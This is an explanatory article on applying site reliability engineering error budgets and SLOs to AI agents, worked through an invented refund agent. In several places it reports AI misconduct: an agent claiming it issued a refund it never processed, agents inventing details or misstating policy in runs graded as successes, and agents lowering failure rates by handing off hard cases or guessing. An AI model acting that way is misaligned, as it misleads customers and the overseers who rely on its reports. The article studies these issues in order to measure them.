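# Error budgets from site reliability engineering applied to AI agent failures

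## How service level objectives, nines and error budgets work

An error budget is the amount of failure that the people who run a software service agree in advance to tolerate over a set period, such as a month or a quarter. A web service that aims to answer 99.9% of its requests successfully has an error budget of 0.1% of requests. Developers may keep changing the service while some of the budget is left. Once it runs out, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service recovers. The practice is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), an approach to running large computer systems that Google began developing in 2003. *AI in SRE*, a recent account of Google's own operations by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still describes service targets and error budgets as the industry standard.

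An AI agent carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a file. Agents also fail some of the time, and an error budget seems like a natural way to decide how often is acceptable. Whether it works for agents depends on the method's assumptions about failures, which are easiest to see in the dispute that Google's engineers designed it to settle.

### Developers who ship and operators who carry the pager

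Companies have traditionally had one team write software and another run it. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's SRE team, writes in the *Introduction* to the company's book on SRE that this split brings the two teams into conflict. Developers want to launch features and see people use them, while operators want the service not to break while they are on call. Most outages follow a change, such as a new feature, a new configuration or a new pattern of traffic, so every launch is a risk for the operators. They protect themselves with launch reviews, which may come to include a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which attract less scrutiny.

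Sloss took over a production team of seven in 2003 and ran it as a software engineer would, hiring people who would get bored doing repetitive work by hand and write programs to do it instead. Google capped operational work at half of an SRE's time to leave the rest for engineering.

That changed who ran the systems but didn't end the quarrel. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, the company still judged developers largely on how fast they shipped and SREs on how reliable the service was. Developers also knew more about the effort that went into the code, while SREs knew more about the state of the live service. So they argued over how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a small share of the traffic (a "canary") before giving it to everyone. Most teams had settled on an informal balance, but they could rarely show that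 it was the right one and didn't just reflect which engineers negotiated better. Google wanted both sides to agree on a number in advance.

### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured ratio of good events to all events that count:

SLI = good events ÷ total events

Google's *Implementing SLOs* includes examples of service level indicators expressed as ratios, such as the share of web requests that succeeded and the share of stock checks that used data less than ten minutes old. Engineers also use the term for other measurements, such as average response time, which fit the broad definition in Google's *Service Level Objectives*. Ratios are practical because they always run from 0%, where nothing works, to 100%, where nothing fails, so subtracting a target from 100% gives the share of failures it permits.

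A service level objective (SLO) is an internal target for an SLI over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with customers that attaches consequences to missing a target, typically a rebate or a penalty. Google suggests telling them apart by asking what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO, though many people call it an SLA.

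A service can have both an internal target and a contractual one. Google might promise business customers of its office software 99.9% availability each quarter, accept contractual penalties for falling short, and hold its own engineers to a stricter target. The gap gives the engineers room to deal with a chronic problem before customers have a claim. The error budget is based on the internal target, so a team can overspend it a little without breaking the contract.

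Availability, a very common SLI, is the share of time a service is up or the share of requests it answers without a technical error. Engineers describe a strict target by its number of nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Google has advertised "three and a half nines", meaning 99.95%, for its cloud computing service. Each added nine cuts the permitted failure to a tenth. A three-nines target permits 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. The times below come from Google's *Availability Table*, and the last column applies the same percentages to a million requests.

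| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in a year | Failures allowed per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days | 10,000 |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 1.83 days | 5,000 |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours | 1,000 |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 4.38 hours | 500 |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes | 100 |
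| 99.999% (five nines) | 26 seconds | 5.26 minutes | 10 |

Each added nine changes the percentage only slightly but makes the target much harder to meet. An engineer paged at night could easily use up the 4.32 minutes of downtime that four nines allows in 30 days just finding a laptop and logging in. At four nines and above, a service therefore has to recover from most faults without waiting for a person.

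### The budget as a number of failures

The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. Teams usually state it as a count:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × total events in the period

In one Google example, a system serves 2.5 million requests a day with a daily target of 99.99%. One request in ten thousand may fail, so the system can return 250 errors that day and still meet its target. In another example, from Google's chapter on implementation, a service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors. An outage that produces 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

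Counting this way puts very different incidents on one scale. The same chapter gives the example of an imaginary mobile game whose servers receive 3,663,253 requests in four weeks. The starting target is a lenient 97%, which allows 109,897 failures. A faulty release breaks the game for four hours and causes 14,066 errors, which use up about 13% of the budget. A failed database server takes 20 hours to restore and causes an estimated 72,000 errors, or about 65% of the budget. The company has had only one such server failure in five years, but it has two or three bad releases every year. On average, server failures use 13% of a four-week budget per year and bad releases use between 26% and 39%, so the engineers should fix the release process first.

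### Why 100% is the wrong target

An error budget only makes sense if some failure is acceptable. Google's engineers think almost every service should accept some, though many managers would rather ask for none. One of the engineers' reasons is that reliability gets more expensive as it improves. Google estimates that one further increment may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. The money goes to spare machines and to engineers' time, which then isn't spent on anything users would see.

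Extra reliability may add little revenue. If a service earns $1 million and all its requests are worth the same, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% rescues 0.09% of requests, worth $900. The extra nine loses money if it costs more than that. This calculation leaves out lost trust and bad publicity, which Google's engineers concede are very hard to measure, so it undervalues reliability for services whose customers leave after one day of failures.

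Users stop noticing improvements in reliability once a service fails less often than the devices and networks they use to reach it. These include a phone or laptop, a home network and an internet provider. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Someone with a 99% reliable phone cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. This argument depends on the failure looking like a bad connection, where the page does not load and the user tries again. Trying again is not an option when a car's brakes fail, and Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from the rule.

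The need to change a service is the main reason the error budget takes the form it does. A team that had to keep a service at 100% could never update it, because updates are the most common cause of failure. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and its *Results of Postmortem Analysis* reports similar figures. *Results of Postmortem Analysis* tallies the eight most common triggers from 2010 to 2017, using a sample of thousands of postmortems, the reports Google engineers write after significant outages. New program versions made up 37%, configuration changes 31% and hardware 2%.

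These records come from one company and stop in 2017. In 2026, however, Google still listed configuration and program changes as one of the main sources of outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of outage data from web, cloud and gaming services, similarly found that configuration errors caused most cloud failures, ahead of overloads and network trouble. A configuration error is not quite the same as a configuration change, since a wrong setting can go unnoticed for months before it causes harm.

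Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, had two outages of this sort in late 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the first to a change in database permissions and ruled out an attack. Cloudflare (2025) put its length at about two hours and ten minutes, which is three months' worth of the downtime allowed at three nines. On 5 December the network failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, engineers had changed an internal testing tool while rolling out protection against a critical vulnerability in widely used web software. Forbidding changes would have prevented the outage but left customers without that protection.

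Delaying changes can also cause outages. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a payments system failure in March 2022 that began when engineers removed a database field. The engineers had already removed every use of the field from the code, but one part of the system released new versions so slowly that its running version still needed the field. Walcer and colleagues conclude that teams should release more often, with proper testing, because long gaps between releases make it very hard to tell whether a change is safe.

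A service can be too reliable if reducing failures below a certain level doesn't help users and leaves them with fewer features. Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. Its engineers have deliberately taken an internal service called Chubby offline because it had been so reliable that other teams had come to expect more than its target level of service.

### The release-control loop

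The budget turns this reasoning into a routine, which Google runs by the quarter:

1. Product management sets the SLO.
2. The monitoring system measures what the service achieved. Google's engineers describe it as a neutral third party in the dispute between developers and SREs.
3. The gap between the measured level and the target is the budget that remains.
4. While budget remains, developers may release new versions. When failures have used it up, releases stop for a time and the engineers put more effort into testing and into making the system resilient.

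The target in the first step is a business decision. After Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for the site than for its business software, because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more.

Suppose an outage in the first week uses up 1,500 of the service's budget of 3,000 errors. Developers who wanted to skip some tests on the next release will probably ask for more testing themselves, because they can see that another outage of the same size would stop their releases. If the budget were untouched, the SREs would have little reason to object to a risky launch. Sloss concludes that SREs should give up zero outages as a goal and that both teams should aim to spend the budget on the fastest feature development it allows.

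Failures count against the budget no matter who caused them. If a data centre outage uses up half the quarter's budget, developers may have to release less often for the rest of the quarter, even though they did nothing wrong. Google justifies this by saying that everyone shares responsibility for uptime. Whether that is fair is debatable, but it spares teams an argument about blame after every incident. A team that keeps running out of budget can also ask for a looser SLO, which at least makes it explicit that the team is accepting more failures in exchange for more features.

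Google's engineers acknowledge that stopping all releases when the error budget reaches zero is a crude rule. They compare it to "bang-bang" control, in which a device is either fully on or fully off. Teams can instead slow their releases as the budget runs low, or roll recent ones back.

An error budget works only if someone has the authority to stop a launch, and Google admits that developers may not accept a freeze unless management imposes it. It therefore wants everyone to agree beforehand on a written error budget policy. Under Google's conditions, product managers must accept that performance below the target is bad enough to spend engineering time on, developers must accept that they will reduce risk when the budget is gone, and the operations team must believe it can defend the target without burning out. An organisation that has not made this commitment will report the SLO but not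 use it to make decisions.

The loop also has to govern more code changes than it used to. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineering organisations adopting AI coding tools aim to produce four times as many. If each change carried the same risk as before, bad releases would use up a fixed error budget four times as fast.

### What the loop takes for granted

The loop works only if someone can count the failures. This is easy for a web server because every response carries a status code. In the mobile game example, Google counts codes in the 500s, which signal a server error, as failures and everything else as successes. A monitoring system is neutral because it can do this without judging what the user wanted. If developers and SREs could dispute whether an event was a failure, they would be back to negotiating.

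The loop also depends on each failure being tolerable on its own. A budget of 3,000 errors counts every error equally and limits only the total. That is reasonable when a failed request means reloading a page, but some failures are unacceptable however much of the budget is left. Google gives the example of a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures, which users can put up with while engineers fix it. If the application instead shows one user's private contacts to another, Google's engineers think it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair.

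An error budget also requires something the team can do to reduce failures when the budget runs out. Google halts releases, which works because new versions and configuration changes make up about two thirds of the common triggers in its postmortems. The remaining third, which includes shifts in user behaviour and changes by outside providers, can still cause outages during a freeze. Halting releases would do little for a service that failed mainly because its surroundings kept changing, or because of faults that had been there since the first release and recurred at a steady rate.

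## Why a service can meet its uptime target and still be wrong

An availability figure based on status codes does not measure whether the answers were right. An AI agent can respond to nearly every request and still give many wrong answers.

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. It receives 36,000 requests in 30 days, an average of 50 an hour. Its availability target of 99.9% allows 36 failed requests. The shop also has a 97% target for correctness, the share of tasks with the right outcome, regardless of the response's technical status. A task covers all the work from a customer's request to the final outcome, so each request is one task and the correctness target allows 1,080 wrong outcomes.

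### Counting minutes and counting requests

Engineers can calculate availability from time or from requests:

time-based availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

request-based availability = successful requests ÷ total requests

Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns customers that the same outage can produce different percentages under the two methods. If the refund agent goes down completely for 40 minutes, its time-based availability for the 30 days is 99.91%, which meets the target. If those 40 minutes fall in a busy period with 120 requests an hour, 80 requests fail and the request-based figure is 99.78%, which misses it. If they fall at night, with 6 requests an hour, only 4 fail and the request-based figure is 99.99%.

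Google prefers to count requests rather than minutes because its services run in many places and are almost always serving someone. A company that counts minutes has to decide how many requests must fail before a minute counts as down. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) criticises the 5% threshold that Google used in the contract for its office software. Under that threshold, a period in which 5.1% of requests fail counts the same as one in which 99% fail.

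Counting requests biases the measurement toward busy users. In one large group of users of Google's office software, 1% of active users generated 62% of the events. During an outage, some users give up, which makes the outage look smaller, while some programs retry constantly, which makes it look larger. Hauer and colleagues traced one large customer's poor Gmail figures to an outside application that kept trying to copy the oversized mailboxes of a few users, who could still read their email.

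Hauer and colleagues proposed a measure called user-uptime, which follows each user through time. After a successful request, the user's minutes count as uptime until a request fails. After a failed request, they count as downtime until one succeeds. Gaps longer than a cutoff, 30 minutes for Gmail, don't count at all. Adding up the minutes gives:

user-uptime = all users' uptime ÷ (all users' uptime + all users' downtime)

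The engineers also look for the worst minute, hour, day and so on within a month or quarter. Google Drive and Hangouts, a messaging service, once had the same overall availability for a month. The worst-window figures showed that Hangouts had one four-hour episode of failures, while Drive had failed briefly throughout the month. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, described building a version of user-uptime there for similar reasons.

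Mogul and Wilkes (2019) raise a related objection in *Nines are Not Enough*, that monthly averages don't distinguish many short outages from a few long ones. The averages also count an outage on Black Friday the same as an equally long one on an ordinary day in March, though a retailer would lose far more on Black Friday.

A team running an agent could use these improvements, but they only change how much weight each failure gets. User-uptime still needs a log that marks every operation as a success or a failure. If the refund agent wrongly turns down a customer and the log marks the response as a success, the customer's next few minutes count as uptime.

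### What a status code records

In Google's mobile game example, any response without a status code in the 500s counts as a success. A code in the 200s normally means that the server handled the request. If the refund agent approves a refund for a coat the customer never bought, the program has still run to the end, so the server returns a 200 and the response counts as a success.

For much conventional software, this was a fair way to count. Programmers write explicit rules for turning inputs into outputs and test them before release. The same input usually produces the same output, so a passing test is good evidence that the program will handle that input correctly later. Many of the mistakes that testing misses also make the program stop. In the game example, the faulty release tried to use a value that did not exist, and the mistake showed up in monitoring as thousands of server errors.

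Uptime was never a perfect proxy for correctness. A program with the wrong tax rate will return wrong totals with an HTTP 200 status, and Mogul and Wilkes point out that customers of a storage service may not discover lost data for years or even decades. Still, when a well-tested program responded, the response was usually right.

A successful response is much weaker evidence of a correct result from an agent than from conventional software. Nobody has written a complete set of rules that leads from a customer's message to a refund decision. A language model makes the decision, and it may decide differently if it receives the same message again. The same process produces right and wrong decisions, so the agent can make a wrong one without crashing. The agent's tools don't catch the mistake either. If the agent instructs the payment system to refund £80 to a customer who paid £8, the system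 may carry out the valid instruction and report success.

In 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models, causing wrong answers without an ordinary outage. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users complained, but the trouble initially looked like normal variation.

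According to the company notice that Willison (2025) reproduced in *Anthropic status*, one of the bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September, longer than the four-week window Google recommends for an SLO. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. These bugs were in the systems around the models, and engineers could find and repair them. A model's everyday mistakes may be harder to spot because they have no start date and there is no earlier, better period to compare them with.

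### The refund agent's 1,440 silent failures

Suppose the refund agent answers 99.95% of its requests over the 30 days. The remaining 18 requests end in server errors and use up half of the 36 the availability target allows. Under the release loop, developers may keep shipping changes.

Suppose also that the agent gets 4% of its answers wrong by rejecting valid claims, paying invalid ones or paying the wrong amount. That comes to about 1,440 silent failures, which are wrong outcomes that produce no technical error and so don't appear on the availability dashboard.

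| | Availability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.9% | 97% |
| Failures allowed in 30 days | 36 | 1,080 |
| Failures that occurred | 18 | about 1,440 |
| Share of the budget spent | 50% | 133% |
| Visible in status codes | Yes | No |

There are 80 silent failures for every server error. An outage would have to last almost 29 hours to cause as many failures, and everyone at the shop would notice one that long. Improving availability enough to eliminate all 18 server errors would give only about 17 more customers a month the right decision, assuming the agent handled those requests as well as the others.

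Customers can often recover from a server error because they see it and try again. But a customer whose valid claim the agent rejects may believe the decision was correct, and one who receives too much money has little reason to complain. If a customer disputes a wrong decision and the agent replies, the server records another successful request, which can slightly raise the availability figure.

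### How reliability engineers already measure correctness

It would be an overstatement to say that reliability engineering ignores correctness. Google recommends several indicators that go beyond whether a server responded:

| Indicator | What engineers measure | Example from the mobile game |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Share of responses in full rather than reduced form | The game stays playable but shows generic pictures when it can't load the players' own |
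| Freshness | Share of data updated recently enough | Players see a recent league table |
| Coverage | Share of the records due for processing that the system processed | The program that builds the league table handles all the scores it should |
| Correctness | Share of input records that produced the right value | The league table's entries match known answers |

Google lists correctness as an indicator for data pipelines, programs that turn input records into other records, but notes that a service that answers requests may have a correctness indicator too. It also advises teams to start with indicators that are easy to measure and need little engineering work. Server logs already contain status codes, so a team that follows this advice will probably begin with availability and may never measure much else.

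An indicator's name can also mislead. Google's "quality" indicator measures whether a service has fallen back to a reduced version because a system it depends on is overloaded or broken. A refund agent that runs normally but makes bad decisions would score 100%.

Google describes two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can feed in data for which they already know the right output and count how often the system matches it. The game's engineers do this with hand-picked records every time the pipeline runs. Engineers can also sample real inputs and calculate the right outputs by a separate method, which may be too slow or expensive to use on every input.

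Both methods work well for a league table, because the rules for ranking players by score determine one right answer. But when a customer requests a refund for a jacket that arrived with a torn lining, a full refund, a partial refund or a request for a photograph might all be acceptable, so engineers can't just compare the agent's output with a stored answer. The agent may also decide the same case differently on another day, so passing a test once proves little. Engineers must also build a realistic copy of the payment system so that the agent doesn't send real money during the test.

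The hand-picked cases also have to resemble the real ones, which Google requires even for the league table. Hauer and colleagues only needed to know whether each operation succeeded, but after years of effort they still could not fully reproduce real use of office software with artificial requests. The applications had hundreds of types of operation, and the work depended on what each user had stored. A team testing an agent needs cases that also reproduce how customers explain themselves, leave things out and occasionally lie.

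The second method assumes that someone can build a separate way to calculate the answer, which Google acknowledges may not be possible or practical. Ordinary code can check parts of a refund decision, such as whether the order exists and whether the refund exceeds the price, but it can't easily check whether the agent was right to believe that the lining was torn on arrival. If a program could settle every case reliably and cheaply, the shop would use it instead of the agent. That leaves slower review by people or other models, which can also make mistakes.

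### What AI services promise

Companies that build agents often rent the underlying model from a cloud provider. Three large providers' contracts define errors much as Google's game example does, so a wrong answer from the model doesn't count as an error. The contracts are Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* (last changed in June 2026), AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) and Microsoft's contract for online services (2025).

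| Provider | Credits begin below | What counts as an error | How errors become an uptime figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 99.5% a month for most models | A status code in the 500s | Time counts as down only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row |
| AWS | 99.9% a month | A request that returns a 500 error code | Average success rate over all five-minute intervals |
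| Microsoft | 99.9% over the billing period | A code showing that an operation failed, such as one in the 500s | 100% minus the average error rate per minute |

The formulas can give different results for the same technical failures. If a model service returned server errors to a steady 4% of requests all month, its uptime would be 96% by the AWS and Microsoft formulas, and customers could claim a 25% credit. Its uptime would be 100% by Google Cloud's formula, because a 4% error rate is below the threshold. If the service answered every request but 4% of the answers were wrong, its uptime would be 100% under all three contracts.

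The same technical failure may count in one company's figures and not in another's. GitLab's *AI Gateway* (2025) describes a service that passes programmers' requests to models hosted by Google. When Google's system was short of capacity, it sometimes returned a 429, the code for too many requests. GitLab's gateway returned this to the customer as an error in the 500s, which counted against GitLab's error budget. Under Google Cloud's contract, only codes in the 500s count as errors, so the original 429 would not reduce Google's uptime figure.

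Besides uptime, providers promise speed to some customers. Google Cloud offers customers who reserve capacity a target of 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calculation includes only responses with a success code and more than 75 tokens, regardless of their content. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* mentions credits for some business customers when responses are too slow, but OpenAI makes no such commitment for GPT-6 Astra in that mode. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes ordinary access to Claude as "best-effort" and an older tier with a 99.5% uptime target as no longer on sale.

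These services still have availability problems. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the availability of Anthropic's API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called that substandard for business use. By late August, Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 99.46%. A refund agent that depended on this API would struggle to meet a 99.9% target unless it could retry later or switch to another model, so the shop needs an error budget for availability as well as one for correctness.

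In *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Their Operational Reliability Isn't*, Kurson goes further, saying that no AI laboratory publishes a numerical reliability target for its agents or commits to an error budget. Kurson wrote it for Nobl9, which sells software for managing SLOs and benefits if companies think they lack SLOs. The three cloud contracts don't contradict the claim, but they cover models rather than finished agents, so they can't show whether it is true.

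Providers can reasonably decline to promise that an agent's decisions will be correct. A company that rents out a model doesn't know the shop's refund policy and didn't write the agent's instructions. Writing about networks and storage, Mogul and Wilkes argued that providers should make promises about risks they control, because results also depend on what customers do. Their argument applies even more to refund decisions, so the shop will have to set and measure its own correctness target.

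Companies that run AI systems for their own staff also tend to start with speed and server errors. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), a conference talk about the AI platform at the financial data company Bloomberg, gives two worked examples of SLOs. In the first, a model should start responding, measured by its first token, within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of traffic over a rolling day, which leaves an error budget of 0.1%. In the second, 99.9% of requests should not return a code in the 500s.

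A fast first token matters to someone waiting at a screen, but the refund agent may produce it before looking up the order, as the first word of "Thank you for your message". Griffith and Furino called the correctness of a model's output a key issue and mentioned using one model to evaluate another, but neither of the example SLOs they worked through measured correctness.

Contracts can cover correctness. The same Microsoft document that contains the error-code terms for AI models also covers the spam filter in its business email service. Customers can claim credits if the filter catches less than 99% of incoming spam for more than a quarter of the billing period, or if it wrongly marks legitimate business email as spam more than once per 250,000 messages. Spam filtering suits this kind of promise because the filter makes the same yes-or-no decision an enormous number of times and recipients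 can often see when it was wrong. Even so, customers must accept that the classification is subjective and that Microsoft will estimate the rates in good faith from evidence customers submit. The promises also exclude messages mostly in a language other than English.

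## Deciding what counts as a failed agent task

The shop can't measure the refund agent against its 97% correctness target until it decides what to count and what makes an outcome correct. Google suggests separating an indicator's specification, the result that matters to users, from its implementation, the way engineers measure it. For a home page, the specification might be that it loads within a tenth of a second. Specifying a correct refund takes several decisions, and each can change the reported failure rate even if the agent's behavior stays the same.

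### Calls, steps, tasks and goals

An agent handles a refund request through several model calls. In each call, the language model reads the conversation so far and produces a message or an instruction to a tool. A step is one action through a tool, such as looking up an order. A task is the whole request. The customer's goal is to get the refund settled, which may take more than one task if the first decision was wrong.

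Suppose the invented shop's 36,000 tasks average ten model calls and five steps each. The agent gets 1,440 tasks wrong, each because of one bad call that led to one bad step. Some customers come back about the same purchase, so the tasks represent only 32,000 goals. The agent corrects some of its mistakes when customers come back, which leaves 800 goals unmet.

| Unit | Number in 30 days | Failures | Failure rate |
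|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 360,000 | 1,440 | 0.4% |
| Step | 180,000 | 1,440 | 0.8% |
| Task | 36,000 | 1,440 | 4% |
| Customer goal | 32,000 | 800 | 2.5% |

The agent misses a 97% target only if the shop counts tasks. Counting calls or steps makes the agent look better because one bad step can spoil a whole task. If each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five steps of a task succeed about 96% of the time (0.992⁵). An agent could even lower its failure rate per step by looking up every order twice. Step figures still help engineers find which tool is causing trouble.

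Measuring by goal comes closest to what customers care about, but someone has to work out which requests belong together, and a customer who had to ask twice still counts as a success. A return visit also doesn't prove that the earlier answer was wrong. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024 on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, most of them handled by people. After 43% of the chats, the customer got in touch again about the same issue within seven days.

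The task is usually the best unit for a budget because someone can check the result when it ends, and because it matches what the customer experiences as one request. The shop can track return visits separately.

### Judging the outcome

An agent can tell a customer that it has processed a refund without calling the refund tool. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article for Salesforce, describes such a customer leaving satisfied while the invoice stays open. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an outcome as the final state of the environment, so a flight booking succeeds if the reservation is in the database, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

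In *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) graded agents by comparing the database after each conversation with the state it should have reached. Whether a task counts as failed often depends on whether the grader checks the database or reads the conversation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations on a later version of the test, and a language model that graded the transcripts agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of them.

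Checking only the final state can also miss failures. If the policy requires the agent to reject a claim, the payment system should be unchanged afterwards, but it would also be unchanged if the agent had done nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. The shop therefore needs to check that the agent made a decision and told the customer about it.

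An agent may also reach the right state by breaking rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench and checked the runs scored as successes for violations, such as misstating the policy, inventing details or ignoring a customer's stated preference. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of these runs contained at least one. GPT-5, one of the three models, did the grading, so the exact shares depend on its judgments. The shares also count small slips along with serious ones, but even the lowest is far above the 3% failure rate the shop allows.

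A reasonable definition for the shop would require all of the following:

- The payment system shows the refund the policy allows, or no refund if it allows none.
- The agent changed no other records.
- The agent carried out required checks, such as verifying the customer's identity.
- The customer received a true account of the decision.

Definitions written in advance will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. The airline might have objected, so whether this was a failure depends on whose interests the definition is meant to protect. Anthropic suggests writing test tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Before it sets a target, the shop could have two experienced employees independently judge a few hundred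 old requests. If they disagree about 5% of the requests, a 3% error budget is too small to measure reliably until the definition is clearer.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. This requires a clear idea of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents generally lack all three. A refund agent is an easier case than a general assistant because it does one job under a written policy, though customers can still bring it situations nobody foresaw.

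### Refusals, partial results and reversals

A refusal may be exactly what the policy requires. Im sorts outcomes by whether the agent should have changed the records and whether it did:

| | Agent changed the records | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Change was due | Correct action | Missed action |
| No change was due | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

If the shop counted every refusal as a failure, the agent would score better by paying invalid claims, but if refusals always counted as successes, it could reject every claim without penalty. Counting all refusals as failures makes sense only when no request should be refused. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this in a test of simple, harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its score on the paper's strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

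The shop also has to check the refund amount, which the four categories don't cover. An £80 refund on an £8 purchase would count as a correct action, because a refund was due and the agent made one.

An error budget counts failures, so it is better to grade a partly completed task as a pass or a fail than to give it partial credit. Suppose three customers each return three shirts and the agent refunds only two of each customer's shirts. If each task earned two thirds of a point, the three would add up to a single failure, although all three customers have a reason to complain. In CRMAgentBench, the Salesforce test that Banerjee describes, a task passes only if every required check passes. Where graders use a scale, the shop can set a passing score, such as four out of five for an explanation. It should choose that score before it sees the results, since changing it would change the failure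 rate.

Some failures come to light only when an employee overturns the agent's decision days later. The shop could treat grades as provisional for a week, the period Wang and colleagues used for repeat contacts, and then count each failure on the day of the original decision. If it counted them on the day of the reversal, a release that caused errors on Monday might appear harmless until Friday. Employees should also record why they overturned a decision. A manager may refund a loyal customer as a favour even though the agent applied the policy correctly, and that refund shouldn't count against the error budget.

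### Handovers to staff

Many agents can pass a difficult request to a person. Suppose the refund agent now hands 12,000 of its 36,000 requests to staff and gets 720 of the remaining 24,000 wrong. The shop could report three very different failure rates:

| Treatment of handovers | Failures | Tasks counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 720 | 24,000 | 3% |
| Counted as failures | 12,720 | 36,000 | 35% |
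| Counted as successes | 720 | 36,000 | 2% |

Excluding handovers rewards an agent for handing over difficult requests, although it seems fair because the agent didn't decide them. An agent that kept only the 100 easiest requests might have no failures. Suppose the agent used to decide all 36,000 requests and got 1,440 wrong, and it now hands over the hardest 12,000, which accounted for half of those mistakes. Its failure rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, which just meets the target, although it decides no request better than before.

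Customers may well be better off when the shop's staff decide the hard cases. But this takes staff time, which the correctness figure doesn't include.

If every handover counts as a failure, however, the agent scores better by guessing, even when it has little idea of the answer, because a handover always uses up some of the budget while a guess does so only if it is wrong. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, come close to this rule. They treat a transfer to a human as a rejection of the customer, so it is a failure whenever the customer should have received what they asked for.

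A separate coverage target solves most of the problem. Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without passing them to staff, much like the share of records that a data pipeline processes. An 80% target would allow the shop 7,200 handovers in 30 days. The agent's 12,000 would use 167% of that budget, even though its correctness was on target. An agent trying to improve its coverage by guessing would use up its correctness budget instead. Excluding handovers also shrinks the correctness budget from 1,080 wrong outcomes to 720, which is 3% of 24,000 tasks.

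Coverage doesn't distinguish necessary handovers from needless ones. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into checking programs, includes a check that compares whether a handover was warranted with whether the agent made one, and fails the agent for either a needless handover or a missing one. Someone has to judge what was warranted, so the shop might do this for a sample and use the coverage figure for everyday monitoring. Problems outside the agent can also cause a rise in handovers. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists missing tools, incomplete knowledge bases and unclear policies among the possible causes when an agent declines too many tasks.

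The timing of a handover also matters. In the Alibaba experiment, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, while 345 others worked without it. The agent shortened chats and had little effect on repeat contacts, but customers rated the routine chats substantially lower. Workers who took over maintained service quality when the problem was beyond the agent's ability. They did less well when the system called them in because the customer was already frustrated, partly because they made less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues tested a system from 2024, and newer agents may frustrate fewer customers. Still, a company that stopped measuring at handover would miss the damage the agent had already done.

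### Separate budgets for separate behaviours

Combining several measures into one quality score can hide serious failures. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision in 90% of tasks, is polite in 100%, explains itself clearly in 99% and answers on time in 99%. The average is 97%, even though 3,600 customers received the wrong decision.

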